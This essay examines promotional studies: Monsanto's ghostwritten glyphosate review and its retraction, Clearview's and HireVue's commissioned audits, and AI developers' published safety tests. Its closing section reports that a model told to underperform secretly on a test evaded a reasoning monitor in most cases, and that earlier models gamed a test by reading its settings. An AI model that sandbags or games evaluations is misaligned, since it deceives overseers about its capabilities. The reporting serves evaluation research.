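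Heydens was remembering events from 15 years earlier, so the 1999 emails are better evidence. Wisner Baum's *The Monsanto Papers*, a list compiled by a law firm representing people suing Monsanto, describes several of them. In April, Heydens commented extensively on a draft of the genetic damage section in correspondence with Douglas Bryant of Cantox. In September, he sent a colleague a nearly complete draft and wrote, "I'll strangle Kroes or Williams if they ask for any re-writes!!"

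Another exchange, *Roundup documents* (Heydens, 1999), gives a clearer idea of who controlled the text. In June, Bryant reported that Williams had finished his final edits and was pleased with the document, but that Kroes had not yet commented. Heydens replied that he would review the final manuscript himself before it went to the publisher. Both men seem to have called the outside scientists "the reviewers", an odd term for people writing an article.

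Munro became an author late in the process. According to Gillam's *Praise & Polo Shirts*, Heydens sent him the text, tables and references in July 1999 and said that he had "sprouted several new gray hairs during the writing of ...". Heydens also told Munro that "everyone at Monsanto has agreed with adding you as an author".

When the review came out, Lisa Drake, who worked in government affairs at Monsanto, congratulated colleagues in a message preserved in *Kudos on Publication of Roundup Tox Paper* (Carr, 2000). She thanked seven employees for three years of "data collection, writing, review and relationship building with the papers' authors". The papers were this review and a companion article on wildlife and the environment. In the same message, Drake credited both papers to "internationally acclaimed experts".

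Monsanto denied that its employees had ghostwritten the review, and Heydens testified that he had made only "minor editorial contributions". That is hard to reconcile with his complaint about grey hairs, and harder still with Drake's thanks for three years of work. The emails are more reliable than the testimony, because nobody was suing Monsanto over the review when its employees wrote them. But they don't show who first drafted each section, and some of the text may have come from Cantox.

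### How ghostwriting and guest authorship work

*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes how drug companies usually arrange such articles. The company decides which messages it wants in print and hires a communications firm. In 2010, these firms charged between $18,000 and $40,000 per manuscript. A writer at the firm drafts the article from the company's summaries of the data. Once the company has approved the draft, the firm offers it to an academic, who may revise it heavily, lightly or not at all. The firm then gives the academic a cover letter and a clean copy to send to the journal. Some firms also delete their own names from the electronic file.

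Academics often feel entitled to sign a company's draft because they have read it, agree with it and have made some changes. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* objects that the company has already put its messages in by then, and that the academics may never have analysed the raw data. Someone editing a finished draft can correct its mistakes, but is less likely to notice a study the writer left out.

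Monsanto's arrangement resembled drug-company ghostwriting, but its own scientists did much of the work that a drug company would give to a hired writer, and Cantox coordinated the outside scientists and the submission. Monsanto's employees also appeared in the acknowledgements, whereas a ghostwriter may not be mentioned at all.

Ghostwriting and guest authorship usually occur together, but here the evidence for ghostwriting is stronger. The emails make it very likely that Monsanto's employees wrote a substantial part of the review. If they did, it was ghostwritten, because none of them was a named author. Whether Williams and Kroes were guest authors depends on how much they did. According to the 2015 email, they edited the review as well as signing it, and Bryant's report confirms that Williams edited. Heydens would also have had no reason to worry about rewrites if Williams and Kroes had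 no say. It is therefore quite possible that both men believed every word. By comparison, Jeffrey Lisse received a complete draft of the ADVANTAGE paper from Merck, but the company's employees were listed as authors beside him.

Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026) contains the best defence of the arrangement. Borgert, a pharmacologist who has consulted for Monsanto and its current owner, Bayer, expects a company to supply written summaries of its own studies, since "there are only so many ways to describe" them. He adds that the rules on authorship were looser in 2000. But when the interviewer asked about a case where company employees did the writing and outsiders only edited and signed, Borgert said the employees "probably should have been authors", even by the standards of the time. He would not call it ghostwriting, because the acknowledgements named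 them, but that is mostly a disagreement about terminology.

### Why a review is an efficient way to reassure

A trial can produce a result its sponsor doesn't want. Merck ran the ADVANTAGE trial to promote Vioxx, then had to explain heart attacks among the participants. A review can't surprise its sponsor in this way, because its writer knows what the studies found before deciding how to describe them.

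Reviews are also cheap. Monsanto had already paid for its studies, so the additional cost was staff time, consultants and any payments to outside scientists. In his 2015 email, Heydens, a manager, tried to reduce even that cost by bringing in experts only for the contentious subjects and having employees write the rest.

The writers also decide which studies to include, how much weight to give each and whether a tumour in a treated rat is a sign of harm or a coincidence. Honest reviewers must make the same decisions, and a reader who hasn't seen the excluded studies can rarely tell whether the choices were fair.

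Finally, a company gains credibility when outside experts sign its review. A Monsanto report saying that Roundup is safe would have persuaded few of the company's critics. In 1999 Monsanto was setting up what it called a Scientific Outreach Plan, and Heydens (1999), in *Scientific Outreach Council Meeting*, said that the company's opponents were "extremely well Networked but we are not". He wanted influential outside experts to work on Monsanto's behalf, openly or behind the scenes. Drake later described the review as one of the first examples of this approach in agriculture.

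The company also had commercial reasons. Its glyphosate patent was expiring in 2000, and it had recently begun selling seeds for crops that survive being sprayed with Roundup. Drake planned to use the review to defend both products and to distinguish Roundup from cheaper copies. She asked colleagues to pass it to anyone who could use it in "defending or building Roundup sales". The consultants had asked about the cost of reprints in June 1999, before the manuscript was finished. On this evidence, the review was a promotional study, whether or not its conclusion was correct.

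### Twenty-five years of citations

Drake predicted that people would come to regard the review as "the" reference on Roundup's safety. In a 2025 study, Alexander Kaurov of Victoria University of Wellington and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, traced citations of the review in research, government documents and Wikipedia. They summarise the study in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025). The review is among the 0.1% most cited academic works on glyphosate, and the vast majority of the papers that cite it do not mention its origins. According to WDET's *The Metro* (2026), hundreds of academic papers and dozens of government documents cite it.

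In 2011 the Canadian Forest Service used the review to answer a question about cancer, and told readers that reviews by "highly qualified professional toxicologists" were among the most credible sources available. Monsanto had hoped the three authors' credentials would make readers trust the review in this way. Public health agencies in the United States and New Zealand were still citing it without a warning after 2017, when the emails were already public.

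But a citation doesn't prove that a regulator relied on the review. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited it in 2016 when it found glyphosate "not likely" to cause cancer, but the agency had many other studies to consider. The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment, and that its staff had understood Monsanto's role from the acknowledgements. Kaurov and Oreskes show that the review was widely cited, but not how many decisions would have been different without it. The review probably had more influence on people who never looked at the underlying studies. Kaurov and Oreskes quote a Wikipedia user in southern France who heard someone cite Wikipedia's article to tell a meeting of farmers that glyphosate does not cause cancer.

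### Eight years from exposure to retraction

The journal retracted the review in November 2025, more than 25 years after publishing it. The delay is harder to excuse for the eight years after the emails became public than for the first 17, when nobody outside the project could have known about them.

In Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), Martin van den Berg, the editor who retracted the review, explains that he took over the journal long after 2000 and had received no direct complaint about the review until Kaurov and Oreskes wrote in July 2025. The editors then finished their investigation in a month. Van den Berg accepts that the retraction "could have been done as early as 2017". In 2018, three other glyphosate papers with Williams among their authors received long corrections for not fully disclosing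 Monsanto's involvement.

Because of the delay, Wikipedia's editors could defend citing the review as peer-reviewed and unretracted. Readers took the lack of a retraction as a sign that the paper was sound, when it only showed that nobody had asked the journal for one.

Journals can retract a paper much faster when somebody organises a campaign against it. In 2012 a French-led team reported harm to rats that consumed Roundup and genetically modified corn. Many academics criticised the study, and Krimsky and Gillam found emails showing that Monsanto had organised the calls for its retraction. The journal retracted it in 2013, although the editor found no fraud and described the results as inconclusive, not incorrect.

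Van den Berg's notice gives several reasons for retracting the glyphosate review. Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write it without being named as co-authors, so no one could tell which parts were theirs or how much they had shaped the conclusions. Monsanto may also have paid the authors without their disclosing it. The cancer assessment was "based solely on unpublished studies from Monsanto", although other long-term studies existed (notice quoted in U.S. Right to Know, *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*).

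Kroes died in 2006 and Munro in 2011. Williams, the only surviving author, did not answer van den Berg or Retraction Watch. In 2017, after what *Science* magazine called a quick review, New York Medical College found "no evidence" that Williams had broken its rule against signing ghostwritten papers. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the acknowledgements had properly disclosed Monsanto's help, which "did not rise to the level of authorship".

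### The case against the retraction

Sixty-six scientists have asked the journal to reverse its decision. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue that the retraction notice identifies no scientific error. They also convincingly answer the charge that the review left out studies. Those studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not have provided access to them, and Williams and his colleagues said so in the review. That clears them of hiding the studies, but their conclusion about cancer still depends on Monsanto's own data.

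They also complain that van den Berg apparently never contacted Bryant or the Monsanto scientists whom the review thanks by name. This criticism is fair. Those people had an interest in the outcome, but they were the most likely to know who wrote what, and van den Berg retracted the review partly because that was uncertain.

Borgert and colleagues' claim that later work confirmed the review has more mixed support. They rightly point to regulators who had access to the competitors' studies and reached similar conclusions. But they also cite a 2015 review led by the toxicologist Helmut Greim and a set of 2016 expert-panel papers, and Monsanto was involved in both. One of its scientists, David Saltmiras, wrote in an internal memo that he "ghost wrote" the 2015 review. The panel papers stated that no Monsanto employee had reviewed the manuscripts before submission, but the emails show that Heydens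 edited them.

According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026), the publisher Taylor & Francis is investigating the Greim review and a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. Bayer calls the allegations "absurd" and notes that Saltmiras was a named co-author of the Greim review. A named author can't be a ghostwriter, even if he called himself one, so the open question about that review is how much its other authors contributed. One of them, Christian Strupp, stands by the review's integrity, and Kirkland says he and Kier wrote the 2013 paper themselves.

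Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Ten of the 66 scientists disclosed ties to glyphosate products or related proceedings within the past five years. Greim also signed the editorial, as did Keith Solomon, who co-wrote Monsanto's companion article on wildlife. On the other side, the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's study. Borgert and colleagues link the fund to campaigns of litigation against industry. Jason MacLean, who joined Kaurov and Oreskes in seeking the two further retractions, has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate. Van den Berg says his decision was fully independent and that he will not reverse it.

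### Whether glyphosate is safe

None of this determines whether glyphosate causes cancer. The evidence on that comes from experiments on animals and cells and from the health records of people who use weedkillers, and the retraction doesn't change it. The emails are evidence about who wrote the article, and a review can be right or wrong whoever wrote it. Campaigners who treat the retraction as proof of harm confuse authorship with accuracy, as do defenders who think a correct conclusion would excuse the byline.

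Scientists and official bodies still disagree about whether glyphosate is safe. In 2015 IARC found "limited" evidence of cancer in people, "sufficient" evidence in laboratory animals and "strong" evidence of damage to DNA in human cells. The EPA maintains that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer in humans, and European regulators have also declined to classify it as a carcinogen. However, a US appeals court ordered the EPA to reconsider its finding, and the agency's review was still under way in September 2026 (Martin, *EPA and HHS Expand Scientific Review of Glyphosate*, 2026). In November, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three preliminary analyses linking glyphosate to cancer, according to *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group.

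In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled for Roundup's maker, blocking claims that the company failed to warn users about cancer (Whitehurst and Lieb, 2026, *Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller*). The ruling concerns legal liability, not toxicology. It may also lead to fewer internal documents being released, since lawsuits of this kind made Heydens's emails public.

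### What a reader could have noticed in 2000

A careful reader could have found signs of Monsanto's involvement in the review itself. The acknowledgements thanked the company's scientists for "significant contributions to the development of exposure assessments and through many other discussions", named "key personnel at Monsanto who provided scientific support", and noted that the company had shared data. Munro's address was a consulting firm, and the evidence on cancer came from the manufacturer's unpublished files. The title also named a brand, which Drake pointed out to colleagues as an advantage over makers of generic glyphosate.

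These were reasons to seek a second opinion from someone Monsanto hadn't helped. They didn't prove ghostwriting, because a company's scientists can contribute data and discussion to a paper that others write. Matheson (2016) argues that an article should display the most important facts about its origins most prominently. The review failed that standard because it named three outsiders at the top and put Monsanto's part in the small print.

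Readers could learn only from the emails that Monsanto's employees had spent three years on the project, that one of them had insisted on checking the final text, that the company had agreed that Munro could be an author, and that there were plans for publicity. According to Wisner Baum's list, Monsanto employees were discussing a year after publication whether to give Roundup polo shirts to the people who had worked on the project.

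## Paid audits of Clearview's face recognition and HireVue's hiring software

Only lawsuits revealed what Merck and Monsanto wanted from their studies. Two AI companies, Clearview AI and HireVue, were easier to check because each gave out an outside evaluator's report along with its own summary of it. Both companies commissioned their evaluations. HireVue paid its auditor, while Clearview picked a panel of three, two of whom say they were unpaid.

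### Clearview's perfect score

Clearview collects photographs of faces from websites and social media and sells police a way to search them. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages where it found them.

In October 2019, Clearview's panel rated the company's face recognition software "100% accurate" and wrote that its accuracy was consistent across racial and demographic groups (Lippman, Cassimatis and Renn, 2019, *Accuracy Test Report*). The panel said it had used the same basic method as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group whose test had embarrassed Amazon the year before.

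The ACLU had tested Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how the ACLU used the software to search 25,000 arrest photos for every member of Congress. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested. Nearly 40% of these false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress.

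Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the software incorrectly, according to Inverse's *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software*. The ACLU had left the confidence setting at its default of 80%, while Amazon recommended 95% for police work. A stricter setting would probably have produced fewer than 28 false matches, but a busy police force might also leave the setting at its default.

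Clearview's panel searched for the 535 members of Congress and added 299 state legislators from California and Texas, for a total of 834 people. It searched Clearview's entire database of 2.8 billion images, 112,000 times the number of arrest photos the ACLU had used. The three panellists looked at the two top-ranked results for each legislator and decided, by eye or from the original web page, whether they showed the right person. They found no mistakes. The results for one Texas representative included arrest photos, but that representative had been arrested.

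Jonathan Lippman was a former chief judge of New York State. Nicholas Cassimatis was an AI researcher who had run Samsung's AI research in North America, and Aaron Renn was an urban policy writer who had worked in technology consulting. Haskins and Mac reported for BuzzFeed News that none of them appeared to have any expertise in face recognition. Lippman had known one of Clearview's founders for years, and Cassimatis had met its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, through a mutual friend. Lippman and Cassimatis said Clearview had not paid them, and Renn did not reply.

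The panel's inexperience mattered more for the design of the test than for judging the matches. You don't need special training to see that two photographs show the same senator, but a specialist would probably have asked what the software did when the person wasn't in the database.

### Why legislators were easy to find

A face search can miss a person who is in the database, or it can return a stranger when the person isn't there. The ACLU's test measured the second error. Few if any members of Congress would have been among the arrest photos, so the right answer to almost every search was "no match".

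Clearview's database already contained pictures of the legislators, so every search in the test had a correct match. A stranger's face would have counted as an error only if it had ranked above those pictures. The panel used the ACLU's test subjects but measured a different kind of error.

Politicians are also unusually easy to find, since the web has many clear, well-lit pictures of them, and Clearview needed only two of these to appear at the top of its results. Haskins and Mac note that the database may even have contained the same photographs that the panel used for its searches, in which case the software only had to recognise a copy. Police often search with much worse images, such as frames from security cameras.

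The ACLU raised the problem of people missing from the database in *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign Doesn’t Make Your Face Surveillance Product...*, and accused the company of "manufacturing endorsements". Ton-That answered that Clearview's test was harder because it ran the same photos against a database over 100,000 times larger. A bigger database does make the test harder in one way, because it contains more lookalikes. But it also contains more pictures of the person you are looking for, and its size doesn't show how often the software returns a stranger when that person is absent.

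The sample was also too small to support the claim about demographic groups. Software that failed once in every 280 searches would get through 834 without a mistake about one time in twenty. Software with a 3% failure rate would get through a group of 100 legislators without a mistake about as often. The panel published no figures for separate groups. Liz O'Sullivan, then at the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, objected that legislators do not represent the whole population. Ton-That replied that the test had covered every demographic group in the population, but a test can include a group without including enough of its members to measure the error rate reliably.

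Clearview included the report in a sales pitch to police in North Miami, and its website advertised the perfect score as the result of the ACLU's method. After the ACLU complained, Clearview removed the group's name from the site in January 2020. But in May its lawyer, Ekeland (2020), sent the report to Senator Edward Markey with the comparison to the ACLU still in it.

### What government testing found later

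The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software that companies submit voluntarily. Clearview first took part in 2021, Hill reported in the *New York Times* article *Clearview AI finally takes part in a federal accuracy test*. Its software did well on a test of whether two photographs show the same person, which is how a phone checks its owner's face, but police search for one face among millions.

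Ton-That gave two reasons for this choice in Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle*. He said that NIST required companies to pass this test before taking the harder one when Clearview began its submission, and that only this test broke down results by race. His explanation is credible because Clearview's results on the harder test came out within weeks. Those results ranked the company in the top 10 of nearly 100 vendors, according to Techdirt's *Clearview's Facial Recognition AI One Of The Best In The Business* (2021). Clearview AI announced an accuracy of 99.85% when matching mugshots against a set of 12 million.

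Clearview's software turned out to be very good at finding people in a large set of photographs, roughly as the company had said, but the panel's test was still poor evidence for that. A police chief who rightly distrusted the test in 2019 would have been wrong to conclude that the software was bad.

In NIST's more detailed results, accuracy also varied widely with the type of photograph. In 2024 NIST tested a newer Clearview algorithm on a set of 1.6 million people. In searches for people in the set, the top result was wrong 0.08% of the time with frontal mugshots, 4.4% with profile mugshots, and 4.9% with pictures from immigration kiosks. NIST then made the software stricter, so that only 0.3% of searches for people outside the set returned a false match. At that setting it missed 12.9% of the people in profile photos.

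False matches were also more common in some groups than in others. When NIST chose a setting that gave a false match in 0.1% of searches for men aged 30 to 45 who were not in the database, the rate in the worst-affected group by age and sex was about 1.3%. The 2019 panel could not have found this difference because it never searched for anyone who was not in the database. The figures don't cover race, so they don't contradict Ton-That's statement in *Response from Clearview AI to allegations that it enables surveillance* (2022) that NIST had found "no detectable racial bias".

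Ton-That also said in June 2022 that he knew of no wrongful arrest resulting from Clearview's technology. That November, police arrested Randal Reid in Georgia, reportedly because of a faulty Clearview match. The AI Incident Database lists a $200,000 settlement in the case.

In a second case, police in West Fargo, North Dakota, ran the photo from a bank fraud suspect's fake ID through Clearview, according to A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026). The software flagged Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who had never been to North Dakota. She was in jail from July 2025 until Christmas Eve, and for part of that time Tennessee was dealing with alleged probation violations. Prosecutors dropped the fraud charges after bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes.

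Lipps is suing the city of Fargo and one of its detectives, not Clearview. In her complaint, summarised in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), she accuses the police of treating a lead as proof. MPR News (2026) reported that Fargo's police chief has admitted errors and temporarily banned officers from using other departments' face recognition.

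We can't tell from two arrests how often Clearview's matches are wrong, and there is no sign that either police force had relied on the panel's report. But the arrests show why an officer needs to know how often the software picks out a stranger, which a score of 100% on legislators doesn't measure.

### What ORCAA examined at HireVue

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants. Applicants answer interview questions on a webcam and play short games, and algorithms turn the results into scores for qualities such as adaptability. Some of these algorithms used to analyse applicants' faces as well as their words. In 2019 a HireVue executive said facial analysis could account for 10% to 30% of a score, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

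The privacy group EPIC filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission in which it called HireVue's tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an AI fairness expert, resigned from HireVue's advisory board in 2019 over the company's reluctance to drop video analysis.

On 12 January 2021 HireVue announced that it had removed facial analysis from new assessments, and that an outside audit had reached a favourable conclusion about fairness. The audit didn't cause the removal, because HireVue had stopped using the feature in March 2020, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, and the auditors did their work in April and May. HireVue said that the decision was independent of the audit and that better language analysis had made facial data unnecessary. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, told VentureBeat that bad publicity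 had also played a part. Some older assessments kept the feature until their next annual review.

HireVue's auditor was O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote a well-known book on the harms of algorithms. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's ready-made assessments, hiring people at the start of their careers. The software ranked these candidates. Those at the top got an interview, those at the bottom were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

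ORCAA audited HireVue mostly by talking to people. It asked HireVue's staff, a customer, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the system might fail and what that would mean for them. It then agreed with HireVue on the most serious concerns and reviewed the company's documents on how it built and tested its algorithms. ORCAA did not look at the code or the training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said the company had not limited ORCAA's access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on the people affected.

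One of HireVue's checks was the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb in US employment law. A hiring test comes under suspicion if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A test that passed 75% of men and 61% of women would satisfy the rule, because the ratio is 0.81. HireVue did its own four-fifths calculations. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* notes that ORCAA relied on the company's documents and did not analyse its data independently.

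The audit turned up a problem with the videos that HireVue's software set aside for a person to score, about 5% of the total. An analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how many videos went to a person. ORCAA did not say whether those candidates then got better or worse scores, and it accepted HireVue's word that it had made the changes.

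ORCAA openly said that it had not covered HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as an employee's sales or job performance. HireVue had not yet studied regional accents among English speakers, and it often lacked data on religion and disability. ORCAA wrote that this was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms" and that the use it had examined was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

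### What HireVue told the public

ORCAA's favourable finding begins "The assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", where "the assessments" are the ready-made ones that it audited. In its press release, HireVue (2021) changed the opening to "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised", which made the finding seem to cover every assessment the company sold. HireVue also called the audited use "representative", although ORCAA had written that it wasn't necessarily so.

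Zuloaga's blog post *Industry leadership* (2021), published the same day, quoted more of the finding but also inserted the company's name, this time without brackets. Both the post and the press release mentioned that ORCAA had looked at an assessment for early-career candidates, but neither included ORCAA's warning that the audit was not comprehensive.

Anyone who accepted a legal agreement could download the report. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, had to promise not to share it in any way, so he did not quote it in his article for Fast Company, which Low (2021) reposted in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*. These terms protected HireVue's account of the audit, because ORCAA's own wording was the best reply to the press release. By April 2022, HR Brew had quoted ORCAA's disclaimer in *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really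 mean* (2022).

Engler accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit and of caring more about good publicity than examining itself. O'Sullivan, who had also criticised Clearview's test and now ran a company that monitors algorithms, called ORCAA's analysis "very thoughtful" but said HireVue was undermining the whole field by turning the analysis into marketing.

Parker denied that HireVue had mischaracterised the audit. Zuloaga told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to concentrate on a single use, and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took. But Engler wrote that ORCAA had proposed broader examinations. ORCAA's report fits Zuloaga's account better. It mentions no such proposal, only that ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case that would raise hard questions about fairness. Picking a difficult case is a sensible way to find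 problems, but the case may not be typical, so it can't support a claim about the company's other assessments.

O'Neil did not comment on the dispute. Her colleague Jacob Appel told VentureBeat that complaints about how HireVue had released the results should be seen in light of the lack of legal standards for audits. In its report, ORCAA had also given HireVue credit for volunteering when most companies avoid audits. That credit is fair. O'Neil has explained that companies avoid audits because their lawyers fear an auditor will find a problem the company can't fix. With so few willing clients, an auditor has little incentive to correct a client in public.

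HireVue could have commissioned a more thorough audit. Brookings compares ORCAA's work with an audit of Pymetrics, another hiring software company, by researchers at Northeastern University. The researchers examined documents, data and source code for seven models, some of them randomly selected, and did not tell Pymetrics in advance what they would do. They received their funding before delivering the results and kept the right to publish. Both sets of auditors were paid, so payment alone doesn't explain the difference. Brookings suggests, plausibly, that the academics were freer to be rigorous because they had other income, but two audits are too few to show this.

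HireVue later commissioned broader reviews, including a 2023 bias audit that covered several job levels and uses. Before the auditors had finished, the company presented that audit as proof that it was at the forefront of good practice.

### From a narrow finding to a broad claim

The two evaluations were very different tests, but the companies used them in much the same way. Each company took a finding that was probably true of what the evaluators had examined and advertised it as a verdict on the product.

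| | Clearview | HireVue |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | Whether the software could find 834 legislators whose pictures were in its database | One use of the ready-made assessments, through interviews and company documents |
| What the company claimed | 100% accuracy across all demographic groups | HireVue's assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias |
| What customers do with it | Police look for unknown people, often from poor images, who may not be in the database | Employers rank and reject applicants for many kinds of job, sometimes with custom assessments |

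ORCAA stated the limits of its audit, but HireVue left them out of its press release, so reading the original report was enough to correct the claim. Clearview's panel made the sweeping claim itself and included no disclaimer, so a police department that read the whole report would still have had to work out that the legislators were already in the database. Checking what was tested is also useful for the safety tests that developers of general AI models publish, where one score may cover only a few of the ways people use the model.

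No internal memos have come out to show what either company intended. The case for calling Clearview's report a promotional study is fairly strong, because the panel copied the form of a critic's test, left out the error that the critic had measured, and produced a number that the company used in its sales pitch. ORCAA's audit of HireVue looks like an honest attempt to find problems, and it found at least one, but HireVue's announcement of the audit was promotional.

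## Safety tests that AI developers publish with their models

Developers of general-purpose AI models rely mostly on their own staff to test them, unlike Clearview and HireVue, which brought in outsiders to examine their products. The staff choose which dangers to test for and explain in a system card why the results justify a release.

### From a test score to a release

The biology section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, begins by defining the danger. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model has "High" capability if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and "Critical" capability if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

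Nobody can safely test that directly, so OpenAI looks for an obstacle the novice would face. It assumes that one of the main obstacles is a lack of practical laboratory skill, such as the ability to work out why an experiment failed. It therefore gave Astra four sets of questions about laboratory work and set a threshold for each based on human experts' scores.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse to answer some dangerous questions. A refusal lowers the score even if the model could have answered correctly, so OpenAI also calculated each score with refusals counted as correct.

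| Questions about | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished protocols from experts' own work | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI treated it as High. It exceeded the threshold on the third set only after the adjustment for refusals, so a company that published only raw scores could have reported that the model exceeded just two of the four.

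OpenAI then ran four tests for the Critical level. In one, Astra had to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect its function. OpenAI reasons that this is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly at it may well lack that more dangerous ability. Astra fell short of all four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that the safeguards for a High model were enough.

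The case for release therefore depends on the claims that the model can't do the worst things on the list and that filters and monitors will stop people from misusing what it can do. It fails if the tests understate the model's abilities or if a persistent user eventually gets past the filters and monitors.

### What a critic found in 2025

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examined the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published with their models. Stein-Perlman, who runs a website about developers' safety practices, complained that the companies gave scores and a reassuring conclusion but rarely explained how the scores supported it.

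OpenAI had said that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It reported four biology tests of its o3 model. According to Stein-Perlman, o3 did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the rest. OpenAI did not explain why these scores left o3 below the High level, or what scores would have put it at that level.

Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key stages of making such a weapon. It published results from six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. Astra scored 56% on the virology questions, which looks like a mediocre exam mark but is more than double the 22% that 36 virology experts had averaged.

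If a company doesn't set a threshold before testing, it can look at the score and then decide, even in good faith, that the score is acceptable.

Stein-Perlman also gave examples of weak elicitation. Meta reported low scores on some hacking tests, but when other researchers repeated them with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. On a test of AI research skills, Google DeepMind gave its model one attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score allowing several attempts and got about 0.72. Users can ask again after a bad answer, so the second score is often closer to what the model can do for them in practice.

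Stein-Perlman admitted cherry-picking these examples, because outsiders could see too little of the companies' methods to check systematically. The examples show how large the effect of elicitation can be, but not its usual size.

One reader replied that very high thresholds are reasonable, because short tests leave out the long memory and continued learning that real projects require. That may be right, but the companies should have made that argument in their reports, where others could check it.

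### What the 2026 cards do better

Several of these complaints no longer apply to OpenAI. Its Astra card includes thresholds and expert scores for comparison, and explains how refusals affect the results. For the Critical biology tests, OpenAI used a version of the model that it had not trained to refuse. OpenAI also warns that its tests give only "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because better prompting or longer runs might draw out more.

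The thresholds for the Critical tests are less well supported than those for the High tests. OpenAI based the three newest on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary. It does not say whether it set them before seeing Astra's scores. The order probably made no difference for these tests, because Astra fell well short of the thresholds. On the protein test, for instance, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60.

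OpenAI also retired two of its older Critical tests. It published Astra's scores on them one last time, and both were far below the old thresholds, so it does not seem to have dropped the tests to avoid a bad result. It had a good technical reason to drop at least one of them, because earlier versions of the model had inferred how many correct answers each question had from the name of a setting in the test software.

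Developers still largely choose which threats to test for. OpenAI prioritises biological tests and also uses their results to judge chemical dangers, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. This is a defensible use of limited time, but the results could understate the chemical dangers of a model that is better at chemistry than at biology.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero for committing to look for dangers that weren't already on their lists. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how they would measure it. The scores are for written commitments, so a company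 may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

Testers may also examine a different version of the model from the one customers get. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested pre-release versions of Astra. Outsiders who test before release can hardly avoid this, and the final model may be more or less capable than the one they tested.

A newer problem is that a model might deliberately do badly on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on one set of questions and to hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases. The same monitor had caught nearly all cases from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it would do this without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was deliberately underperforming.

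### Better than the last model

Much of the Astra card compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of these comparisons favour the new model because of how OpenAI built the tests. It built one set of safety tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and another from prompts designed to get past the defences of earlier models.

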